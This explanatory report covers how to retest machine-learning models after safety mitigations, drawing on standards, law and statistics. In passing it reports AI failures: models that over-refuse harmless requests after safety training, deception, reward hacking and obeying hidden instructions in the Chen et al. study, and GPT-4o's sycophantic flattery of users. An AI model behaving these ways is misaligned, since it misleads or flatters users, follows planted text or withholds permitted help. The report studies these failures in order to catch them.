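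Training on varied picture changes can avoid this trade-off. AutoAugment, a set of such changes that its developers chose to improve accuracy on clean pictures, made the network more robust to nearly all the corruptions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also reports that mixing different kinds of change works better than targeting one. For the camera, this means adding varied pictures, not only dusty ones, and repeating the tests for steam and dim light even if the original model passed them.

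It may be impossible for a model to resist two kinds of deliberate attack at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved this for the task by Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and 400 weak ones. In that task, an attacker who moves every feature by 0.4 can reverse only the weak ones. Another attacker may change any feature by any amount, as long as the changes add up to no more than 2. This attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading the same total change over the weak features lowers their average only from 0.2 to 0.195.

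| Classifier uses | Accuracy, every feature moves by up to 0.4 | Accuracy, changes add up to at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Weak features | under 1% | over 99% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. A team that switched from the weak features to the strong one would pass its new test but fail one that the old model had passed easily.

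The conflict was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several attacks at once. On each attack, these networks usually made 5 to 10 percentage points more errors than networks trained against that attack alone. The worst case was an MNIST network trained against attacks with three different limits on the disturbance. It seemed robust to all three when tested with attacks like those used in training, which look for the direction that increases the loss fastest. But training had made that direction misleading, and attacks that don't use it lowered accuracy to 52%.

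A recheck with the training attack would therefore have given a false pass. Even some of the published figures may be too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting the attacks from new random positions, which can uncover more errors.

A model that passes a separate test for each disturbance can still fail when the disturbances occur together. Tramèr and Boneh found that combining a weaker pixel disturbance with a smaller rotation fooled networks more often than either one at full strength. At the cutting machine, separate tests in dust and in dim light don't show whether the model works when it is both dusty and dim.

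### Fine-tuning a language model against one failure

Fine-tuning a language model to correct one behaviour can change others that seem unrelated. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, reports one of the largest recent collections of such changes. In the study, AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each run targeted one failure in a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours to raise the model's scores on three to five safety tests.

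The study also measured side effects by requiring every method to pass tests of general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200 problems) and instruction-following (200 prompts with requirements that a program can verify). A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's.

The winning methods reduced all ten failures and passed all three tests. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Math scores fell by 10 points in the run against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. These results still passed because the tests had so few questions that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the intervals stopped overlapping. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

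A fall in all ten runs is unlikely to be chance. If the runs were independent and each change were as likely to be up as down, the probability of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. The runs shared the same prompts and some of the same models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The selection process may have contributed to the falls, because the agents received no reward for preserving instruction-following beyond the level needed to pass.

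Each of the main runs also scored only one kind of failure, so a method that reduced deception could have increased sycophancy without affecting its score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, which scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together in simulated conversations. They rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model.

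Over-refusal was by far the most common side effect. In the experiment with the smaller model, 73 of 340 versions failed a check, 69 of them for over-refusal. The version with the highest safety score, 48.0, failed a check, and the best version that passed scored 21.6. In the other experiment, 84 of the 90 rejected versions refused too much, and 24 had become worse at mathematics. Without the additional checks, the team would have picked a much less useful model.

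Trade-offs among the ten harmful behaviours were common but small. After training meant to make the 32-billion-weight model safer, 135 of its 340 versions were worse at withholding help with harmful plans. Only two versions got worse on any behaviour by clearly more than chance would explain, and about a third of the versions improved on all ten.

Even two tests of the same failure can give opposite results. When Chen and colleagues let the agents see their scores on only one test for hidden instructions, the best method closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on that test. On two other such tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. The criterion that a mitigation targeted can therefore be the least informative one to recheck, unless the team uses new test cases.

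The tests covered only a few abilities, and Chen and colleagues say their methods may have harmed abilities that were not tested. For example, translation and programming could have become worse without anyone noticing.

### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Although the update was an ordinary product improvement rather than a safety mitigation, it shows that a changed model can pass many checks and still be unacceptable.

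OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before release. Results generally looked good on the company's standard test sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, programming and personality. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

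Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.6 points, and two new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 0.4. The honest answer still scores 0.2 higher if either new reward is added alone, but the flattering answer scores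 0.2 higher if both are added. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards similarly warns that mitigations in learned models can interfere with one another, so the version to test is the one that contains all the changes.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so the cause remains uncertain. Whatever the cause, repeating every existing test could not have caught the problem, because none of them measured sycophancy. After a change, a team therefore also has to consider which new behaviour the change might encourage and add a criterion for it. For example, a team that adds a reward based on users' approval has an obvious reason to test for flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

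### When a partial recheck is enough

A separate guard is different because a team can trace its effects. Suppose the camera team leaves the classifier alone and adds a dust sensor that stops the machine when the air is too dusty. The sensor can only add stops, so it can't cause the system to miss anyone the camera would have detected. But some of the added stops may be needless. The original camera causes two needless stops per shift and the limit is four, so the sensor may add at most two. The team has to measure how many it adds but doesn't need to repeat the tests of crouching people and visitors without vests.

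By the same reasoning, if a language-model filter blocks a share b of the questions in a test and leaves all other answers unchanged, the score can fall by at most b. A model that answers 80% of harmless science questions correctly will still answer at least 79.5% correctly if the filter blocks 0.5% of them. The team can find b by running the filter on the saved questions and answers, which usually takes much less compute than running the model again.

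A partial recheck is defensible if all of the following hold:

- The model's weights, settings and inputs are exactly the same as in the original test.
- The guard can act only in known ways, such as stopping a machine or blocking an answer.
- It doesn't slow the model down, for example by sharing its processor, or else the team measures the speed again.
- The team retests every criterion that the guard can affect, including those that depend on how people react to it.

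The last condition matters at the cutting machine, where additional needless stops could lead staff to switch the system off.

Some changes can affect any answer even though they look like separate guards. Adding noise to each picture before classification alters every input, as does putting a hidden safety instruction before each user's request to a language model, so both call for a full recheck. The effects of lowering the threshold at which the camera reports a person are easier to trace. If the team saved the camera's confidence score for every test picture, it can recalculate the missed people and needless stops at the new threshold without running the model again.

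Retraining a model can also invalidate earlier tests of its guard. The probe in Anthropic's newest filter depends on numbers inside the language model. Retraining changes those numbers, so the old probe may no longer detect harmful requests. Even a guard that checks only finished answers may receive answers in a style its developers never tested. A team that plans to both retrain the model and add a guard should therefore finish retraining before it tests the guard.

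## What do standards and laws require after a mitigation?

Standards and laws generally require a team to look for new problems after a mitigation, but they differ on how much testing is needed. Medical-device manufacturers have to look for risks that a safety measure has created. A draft standard on neural networks goes further and requires a re-evaluation to repeat the original tests, while the EU's AI Act requires a new formal assessment only after certain changes. Most of these texts let the organisation decide how much loss of accuracy to accept.

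A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. In ISO's documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so whether a company has to repeat a test may depend on which of these words the standard uses.

### The loop for medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition of ISO's guidance on applying the standard, *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023).

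Imagine software that looks for bleeding in head scans and moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. A hospital makes 200 scans a day, and 10 of them show a bleed. The software flags 8 of these 10 and needlessly flags 12 others. It often misses bleeds when the patient moved during the scan, so the manufacturer retrains it on blurred scans. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer then has to:

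1. Verify that the product actually contains the retrained model.
2. Verify separately that the retraining worked, for example by testing the model on blurred scans.
3. Judge the residual risk by the same method and criteria as the original risk. If it is unacceptable, the manufacturer looks for further measures, and if none is practicable, it may weigh the risk against the medical benefit.
4. Look for risks that the measure has created or increased, including risks it had already accepted.
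5. Check that it has considered every hazardous situation it identified.
6. Judge the overall residual risk of the device against its benefits.

Suppose the retrained software flags 9 of the 10 bleeds but also 41 other scans. The priority queue grows from 20 scans a day to 50, so a patient with a bleed may wait behind more than three times as many needlessly flagged scans. The manufacturer accepted the risk of such delays when the queue was shorter, so it must now judge that risk again, even though the retraining worked as intended.

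The guidance gives the example of a software change that controls one risk but unintentionally undermines another safety measure in the same program, and suggests updating the risk analysis to find such effects. This works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can often trace what a change affects. But nobody can reliably trace the effects of retraining through a network's weights, so the updated analysis needs new measurements.

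The benefit-risk analysis in step 3 is narrower than the freight company's cost formula because a device manufacturer may not use it to weigh patients' risks against business or economic advantages. The manufacturer might be able to defend missing more bleeds if the device became better at detecting some other condition, but not if the only gain were lower computing costs.

### Judging the risks together

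A device can meet the limit for every individual risk and still be unacceptable overall. Suppose a manufacturer allows at most 1.5 cases of late treatment per 1,000 patients from any one cause. Missed bleeds and the longer queue each cause 1 case per 1,000. Both are within the limit, but the combined risk is 2 in 1,000.

Here the numbers can be added because the harm is the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance says that a manufacturer generally can't calculate the overall risk by adding the individual risks, because the harms differ in kind and severity, and some probabilities, such as that of a software failure, may be impossible to estimate. If many risks are just below their limits, the whole device may need further investigation.

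Safety measures may also conflict. In one of the guidance's examples, staff must never leave an unconscious patient alone, because the patient could fall off the table, and they must also stand behind a protective screen during an X-ray. Each instruction makes sense by itself, but staff can't always follow both. The guidance therefore recommends verifying measures in combination as well as one at a time.

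It also calls for extra care when a manufacturer lets one risk rise to reduce another, for example by accepting more risk to the user to protect the patient. The manufacturer should explain why the trade-off is justified and why the combined risk is acceptable. A mitigation that reduces one hazard but lowers accuracy, leading to more missed diagnoses, would be such a trade-off.

No single method of judging the overall risk is compulsory. The guidance relies on expert judgement, preferably from people with some independence from the designers, and recommends recording the reasons for accepting the risk. Two manufacturers could follow it carefully and still disagree about whether the head-scan software's overall risk is acceptable.

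### What changes when the device learns from data

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying this loop to machine learning. The specification adds no requirements to ISO 14971, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from NSF, a testing and certification organisation.

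ISO's August 2025 draft, *Medical devices*, has no special guidance on judging individual residual risks or risks that safety measures create, and refers manufacturers to the general guidance for both. A loss of accuracy from adversarial training would therefore go through the same steps as the longer queue. The draft does add advice on the overall residual risk, such as documenting the acceptable range of the device's performance and considering how far the device acts without a user.

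The draft defines overfitting as fitting a model too precisely to its training data, and underfitting as not fitting it closely enough. Regularisation is used to reduce overfitting but can cause underfitting. The draft lists too little training time as one cause of underfitting, which happens when early stopping ends training too soon.

It says that a manufacturer that needs to retrain a model to manage a risk should state in its plan what will trigger the retraining, how often to check for that trigger and what the process involves. The plan may also provide for restoring the previous version. The manufacturer can test this by simulating a failed update and checking that the restored version performs as specified.

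The draft's wording on retesting is surprisingly weak, because it says that the manufacturer "can" test the retrained model with new data. It does require the new training data and the new test data to be separate. If the manufacturer changes the underlying design or the acceptance criteria, it has to repeat most or all of the development work.

If a retrained model works well for most patients but poorly for some, the draft lets the manufacturer restrict the intended use and recommends telling users how performance differs between patient groups. The manufacturer of the head-scan software, for example, might exclude children from the intended use if the retrained model misses more of their bleeds.

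The final draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST published as *Medical devices* (2026), distinguishes a model's acceptance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might be allowed to miss at most 5% of tumours. A classifier at that limit misses 5 tumours per 10,000 patients at a clinic where 1% of patients have a tumour, and 20 at a specialist clinic where 4% do. It meets its acceptance criterion at both clinics, but the risk per patient is four times higher at the second. Rechecking the model's accuracy after a mitigation is therefore only part of rechecking the risk.

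SIST's edition and the ISO draft on neural networks both advise manufacturers to set acceptance criteria before testing. So if a retrained model misses 6% of tumours, the manufacturer needs a reason other than that result to raise the allowed miss rate to 6%.

The final draft excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, an exclusion absent from the scope of the August draft. NSF criticises the exclusion as self-contradictory because such models fit the document's own definition of machine learning. The boundary is unclear for some devices, for example one whose language model is restricted to answering "urgent" or "not urgent" and so acts as a classifier. Manufacturers of such devices have to decide whether the specification applies and justify their decision.

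NSF also finds that the specification lists concerns but rarely explains how to measure them. It mentions sample sizes and the detection of gradual changes in performance without giving details on either. A manufacturer could write a plan with all the recommended headings and still test too few patients to notice a harmful loss of accuracy.

### A stricter rule for neural networks

The clearest rule on retesting is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), the December 2025 draft that requires organisations to set their robustness thresholds before testing. Under this draft, a re-evaluation "shall reproduce the initial verification and validation" and must also repeat the checks the organisation made while the system was in use.

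The draft sets out different checks for different occasions:

| Occasion | What to check | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware or software at deployment | Whether the network still meets its thresholds | Recommended |
| Normal use | Recent data against the original thresholds | Required regularly |
| Learning during use | Performance on both the new and the earlier data | Required |
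| Re-evaluation | The original tests and the later checks | Required |

The first check matters because engineers often store a network's numbers less precisely to make it run faster. If rounding lowers the network's confidence score for a person in a camera image from 0.603 to 0.600, a system that only reports people scoring above 0.6 will miss that person, even though nobody retrained the network.

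The rule for systems that learn during use guards against forgetting. For example, a speech recogniser that adapts to a new group of customers might improve from 80% to 91% accuracy for them but drop from 94% to 90% for earlier customers. A test on recent recordings alone would show only the improvement.

When several disturbances can occur together, the draft requires testing meaningful combinations of them, as well as testing each one separately where possible. Testing combinations could reveal the kind of failure that Tramèr and Boneh found when they combined disturbances.

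However, the draft doesn't say that a system must be re-evaluated after every mitigation. Its rule applies if re-evaluations are part of the system's planned life, and its example is a midlife check. A team that retrains a network would normally return to development and then have to validate the result. The draft gives less guidance on a guard added outside the network.

Repeating the original tests also has limits. The draft is about robustness, so a team would have to add its own checks of other properties, such as running costs. If the original tests missed a behaviour, as OpenAI's did with flattery, repeating them will miss it again. The draft advises using data that represent current conditions, which helps when those conditions have changed but doesn't add a criterion that the original tests lacked.

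### Machines and vehicles

The Bureau of Indian Standards' technical report on AI in safety systems lists regularisation among the ways to make a model more robust. It also states that training data added for one mitigation can affect other mitigations, and that resistance to attack can conflict with functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a system, such as an automatic stop, working correctly. At the cutting machine, for instance, a program that holds suspicious pictures for inspection could delay the stop signal.

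Its introduction also warns that repeated retraining can move a model away from rare but critical conditions, because each new batch of data tends to contain many common cases and few rare ones. If the camera team adds 10,000 pictures from ordinary shifts and only five show someone crouching, the model may get better at routine scenes and worse at detecting a crouching person. The report adds that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

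The report provides information and solution concepts, not requirements. A team can use it to justify a full recheck, but it doesn't set a date or a threshold for one.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to mass-produced road vehicles except mopeds. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in AI components, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO already lists the document for revision.

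Such an argument depends on evidence about a particular model. If a manufacturer relies on night-time tests of a pedestrian detector and then retrains the detector to work better in fog, it has to either repeat those tests or show that their results still apply.

### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself. Congress explicitly gave it this power in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the approved plan, it can release the changed version without another application.

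For the head-scan software, a plan might allow retraining on blurred scans if the new version flags at least 90% of bleeds and at most 20 other scans a day. The retrained version in the example flags 90% of bleeds but also 41 other scans a day, so the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

FDA guidance recommends assessing each planned change on its own, how it affects the other changes, and the combined effect of all the changes. That would address the danger of combined changes that OpenAI described with GPT-4o. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may need a new application. The main judgement therefore comes early, when the manufacturer proposes the limits and the FDA decides whether they are strict enough.

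### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. Its strictest rules on product safety apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and in areas such as recruitment and education. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to manage its risks throughout its life. Three parts of the article bear directly on mitigations:

- The provider has to consider how measures taken to meet the Act's various requirements interact, and find an appropriate balance between them.
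- The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable.
- Testing has to take place before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. Robustness alone therefore doesn't make a very inaccurate model compliant. The provider also has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a mitigation lowers accuracy from 94% to 91%, the provider has to measure the new figure and correct the instructions.

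After release, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment aren't substantial.

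The first case is hard to apply because a provider often can't know whether retraining affects compliance until it has tested the new model. It may therefore need to repeat many of its tests to find out whether the law requires a new assessment. For example, if a company retrains a recruitment tool to withstand misleading phrases in applications, the tool could become less accurate for older applicants. That could affect compliance even if the tool's average accuracy stays the same.

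A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Act doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable residual risk. A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify the levels either. A provider that accepts a three-point loss of accuracy still has to justify its choice of that figure.

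### Language-model developers' own rules

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, test it against attacks and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't list which tests a provider must repeat after adding a safeguard, so that depends largely on the provider's own release rules.

OpenAI has committed to testing for sycophancy before release. Anthropic states which version of a model produced each result, which helps readers judge what a test covered.

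Neither practice guarantees a full recheck, and a company can change its own rules without outside approval. By contrast, if a device manufacturer's retrained model misses a limit in its FDA-approved plan, the manufacturer can't simply change the limit and release the model.

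## How should a model be tested again after a mitigation?

Most laws and standards leave the organisation to decide how many cases a retest needs and how to judge a small change in the results. After a mitigation, the team has to show that the new model is good enough. Finding no proof that the model got worse isn't enough, because a small test rarely proves a decline even when there is one.

### The procedure

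Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out a procedure for releasing a changed model. Suppose the freight company retrains its parcel classifier so that altered labels fool it less often. Adapted to this case, and with a test of the whole system added, the procedure is:

1. Fix the criteria. The company keeps its floors of 90% on ordinary parcels and 35% on altered ones. It adds a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss compared with the old model that it declares tolerable in advance. It also lists the subgroups to check, such as handwritten labels, and limits the number of attempts.
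2. Keep the old model, with its exact weights and settings.
3. Develop the new model on other data, then freeze it.
4. Run both models on the same test parcels and the same hardware.
5. Check every criterion and subgroup, including those the retraining wasn't meant to affect.
6. Test the complete system with its safeguards on.
7. Accept the new model, or keep the old one and decide whether to adjust the mitigation or reject it.

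Evaluators should specify whether a criterion applies to the measured result or to the range of true values consistent with it. If the new model gets 40 of 100 altered parcels right, its measured accuracy is above the 35% floor, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

The altered parcels should include new tricks designed to fool the new model, because defences that developers tested only against fixed attacks have later failed against attacks adapted to them.

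ISO/IEC (2025), a specification on testing AI systems, lists successive levels of testing, from pieces of code through the data and the model to the complete system. Testing only the model can miss problems that arise in the system around it. Suppose the parcel line sends a parcel to staff whenever the model's confidence score is below 0.8. If retraining makes the model less confident, the share sent to staff could rise from 4% to 8% while accuracy stays the same. The model would still pass its own test, even though staff might not be able to keep up with the extra parcels.

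### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose the company sets a margin of one percentage point for ordinary parcels and tests both models on the same 2,000 parcels. The old model gets 1,920 right and the new one 1,910. The new model makes 40 errors that the old one didn't (negative flips) and corrects 30 of the old model's errors.

If b is the number of new errors, c the number of corrections and n the number of cases, the change in accuracy and its 95% interval are

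$$\frac{c-b}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This follows from the variance that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives for such paired comparisons. Here the new model loses 0.5 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The interval includes losses larger than the one-point margin, so the new model has not passed.

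Pairing makes the comparison much more precise, because the 1,930 parcels that both models got right or both got wrong cancel out and only the other 70 add uncertainty. If the company treated the two accuracies as results from separate sets of parcels, the interval would run from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8.

At the same rates of new errors and corrections, the company would need about 5,400 parcels for the interval to end exactly at the margin. But the measured loss would be slightly larger or smaller in a new sample, so a test of that size would have only about a 50% chance of passing. The table shows how many parcels would give an 80% chance of passing if 3.5% of the results change.

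| True loss | Parcels needed with a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|
| None | about 2,700 |
| 0.5 points | about 11,000 |
| 0.9 points | about 270,000 |

A model whose true performance loss is just within the margin is acceptable, but hardly any company could afford the testing needed to prove that the loss is that small. Looking for a mitigation with a smaller loss would be cheaper.

The same language model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights twice on about 25,000 questions, using the same command, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or software raised the share to as much as 2.8%. Tiny rounding differences caused these changes, which had almost no effect on overall accuracy. A team should therefore rerun the old model to find out how many answers change between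 right and wrong without any mitigation.

The number of flips is also a poor measure of damage. In the same study, two ways of storing numbers less precisely changed similar shares of the results (8.7% and 9.0%), but one left accuracy unchanged and the other lowered it by 0.8 points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) likewise found that the rate at which old and new models disagree doesn't show which updates do the most harm.

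### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A common statistical test assumes that both models are equally accurate. Each of the 70 changed results would then be as likely to be a correction as a new error, and there would be 40 or more new errors about 14% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this probability is below 5%, so the company could report "no significant difference".

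That report would mean only that the test couldn't rule out equal accuracy, and the test couldn't rule out a loss of 1.3 points either. A smaller test makes the same report easier to obtain. With only 200 parcels, nine new errors and five corrections would mean a loss of two points, twice the margin, yet the probability would be 21%.

Zhang and colleagues simulated how often a team would release an unacceptable model by mistake. The model's score in one subgroup had fallen by 0.022, more than the tolerance of 0.020, and each subgroup had 512 test cases. The table compares two rules.

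| Rule | Released, 1 subgroup | Released, 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the test detects harm | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Release only if the test rules out an excessive loss | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The first rule gets worse with more subgroups because the team corrects for the number of tests by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each one. This reduces false alarms about good models but makes it easier for bad ones to pass.

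The simulated model was barely unacceptable, so releasing it would have done little additional damage. But the first rule can also miss large losses. In another calculation by Zhang and colleagues, the true loss was four times the tolerance and the measurement was imprecise. The team would release the model 56% of the time under the first rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the second.

A test for significant harm is still useful as a warning. Kübler and colleagues designed one for changes that make a language model more efficient to run, and with about 20,000 questions it detected a loss of 0.3 points. They warn that a version that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy.

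### Every subgroup has to pass

Zhang and colleagues explain that a team can test each of ten criteria with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model and still keep the overall risk of releasing an unacceptable model at 5%, provided the model has to pass every test. An unacceptable model violates at least one criterion, so it can be released only if it passes that criterion's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

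Requiring a model to pass every test means more good models will be rejected. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Good models are most likely to fail on small subgroups, because their confidence intervals are the widest.

Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a small network that reads handwritten digits. After further training on all ten digits, the versions they proposed for release averaged about 95.5% accuracy, up from 94.8%, but none passed in any of the five runs. They failed because the test had only 35 to 37 pictures of each digit and the tolerance was three points. With 36 cases and a 5% error rate, the cautious formula they used subtracts about 41 points from the measured change. Even the paired formula would subtract about five points if 3.5% of the results changed.

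The freight company should therefore collect more parcels with handwritten labels instead of waiting for a random sample to include enough of them. If it can't, it could set a wider margin for that subgroup before testing and justify it, or keep sending those parcels to staff.

### Failures too rare to compare

Some failures are so serious that a team wants to see none at all, such as a camera that misses a person in plain view. If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is

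$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 5%. A team that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. More generally, the rule of three says that n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n at this confidence level. To support a rate below 0.01%, the team would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

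Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful releases in 4,000 trials of one of their simulations and gave an upper limit of 0.092% for the release rate. The rule of three would give a lower limit, 0.075%, because it allows a 5% chance of error instead of 2.5%. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Trials of the old model don't count towards the number needed for the new one. If the old camera passed 2,900 trials and the retrained one has passed only 100, the results support a failure rate below 3% for the new camera, not the 0.1% that 3,000 trials would support. The team can reuse the same scenes if the developers haven't trained on them, but it has to run the new model on all of them.

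The trials also have to be independent and typical of actual use. Three thousand frames from one video of the same person are closer to one trial than to three thousand. The rule also gives little protection against attackers, since someone who finds one request that defeats a language model's safeguards can repeat it as often as they like.

### Trying until something passes

Suppose a test gives an unacceptable model a 5% chance of passing. If a team retrains and retests ten unacceptable models independently, the probability that at least one passes is

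$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a team with 100 unacceptable candidates released one of them in 97.5% of trials. Successive versions of a real model usually resemble one another, so their test results aren't independent, and the risk of releasing an unacceptable version grows more slowly than in the simulation. But a team that reuses its test data can also adapt its models to the peculiarities of those cases.

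Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features. They assigned every label at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. A simulated analyst looked for features that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test data, about 13 points too high, when the usual margin of error with 10,000 test examples is about one point.

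The simplest remedy is to use fresh test data for each attempt. That can be expensive, so Dwork and colleagues developed a "reusable holdout," which lets a team use the same test data many times. The team never sees this data. Instead, a program compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the hidden test data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns an estimate with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these estimates, after which the team needs new data.

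In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false result, but the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points, too imprecise for the freight company's one-point margin. Neural networks often do much better on their training data than on new data, and that gap would quickly use up the budget. The company could instead compare the hidden data with a separate development set, because the method doesn't require the first estimate to come from training data.

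Dwork and colleagues also analyse tests that return only yes or no. An independent group could keep the test parcels sealed and tell the developers only whether a model passed. If every answer has been "fail", the developers have learned very little about the parcels. The analysis implies that ten attempts then carry at most ten times the risk of one, even if each new model depends on the earlier answers.

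The company could keep the total risk within 5% by making each of the ten tests strict enough that an unacceptable model has only a 0.5% chance of passing. For the same measured change, each test would need about two and a half times as many parcels as a test with a 5% chance. If the company allowed only three attempts, the threshold could be less strict. The 5% guarantee no longer holds if the developers see scores or the parcels that the model got wrong, so they need other parcels to find out what went wrong.

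### Small losses that add up

Repeated updates can make a model much worse even if every test result is correct. Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. With a margin of one point, five updates that each lose 0.9 points could all pass and together lower accuracy by 4.5 points.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated 200 rounds of updates to a diagnostic program. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on another, and the two measures alternated. The approval policies allowed a five-point margin. When the policy compared each version only with the latest approved one, sensitivity (recall) fell from 78.8% in the original program to 71.5%. When each version had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved one, sensitivity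 stayed close to 78%.

Comparing each version only with the original also worked in that simulation, but it failed in another where the early updates were improvements. Sensitivity started at 69.7%, and later versions could lose much of what earlier ones had gained without falling below the original. Sensitivity ended at 74.9% under this policy and at 79.9% when each version was compared with every approved version. Feng and colleagues designed these simulations to provoke errors, so real programs may deteriorate more slowly. Still, comparing with every approved version takes little extra work if the freight company keeps its old models and can run them on the new test parcels.

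### What can a team leave out?

Full retesting can take a lot of time. If each staged approach to the cutting machine takes two minutes, a full test of 5,400 approaches takes 180 hours. Testing ten retrained versions this way would take 1,800 hours.

The team can use a smaller set of tests to screen the versions first. If it tries each of the ten versions on 300 approaches and gives only the best one the full test, the total falls to 280 hours. The full test has to use different approaches from the screening, because the best version's screening score is partly due to luck.

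The ISO/IEC specification recommends choosing tests based on how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. A mitigation can create new risks, so the team has to update its list of risks before choosing tests.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of test cases that covers a product's main tasks and past failures. These tests run automatically whenever the language model, the prompt templates or the documents the product relies on change substantially. They also help companies that rent a model from a provider. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can update such models without announcing a new version, and tests aimed at particular risks can reveal problems that don't show up in overall scores.

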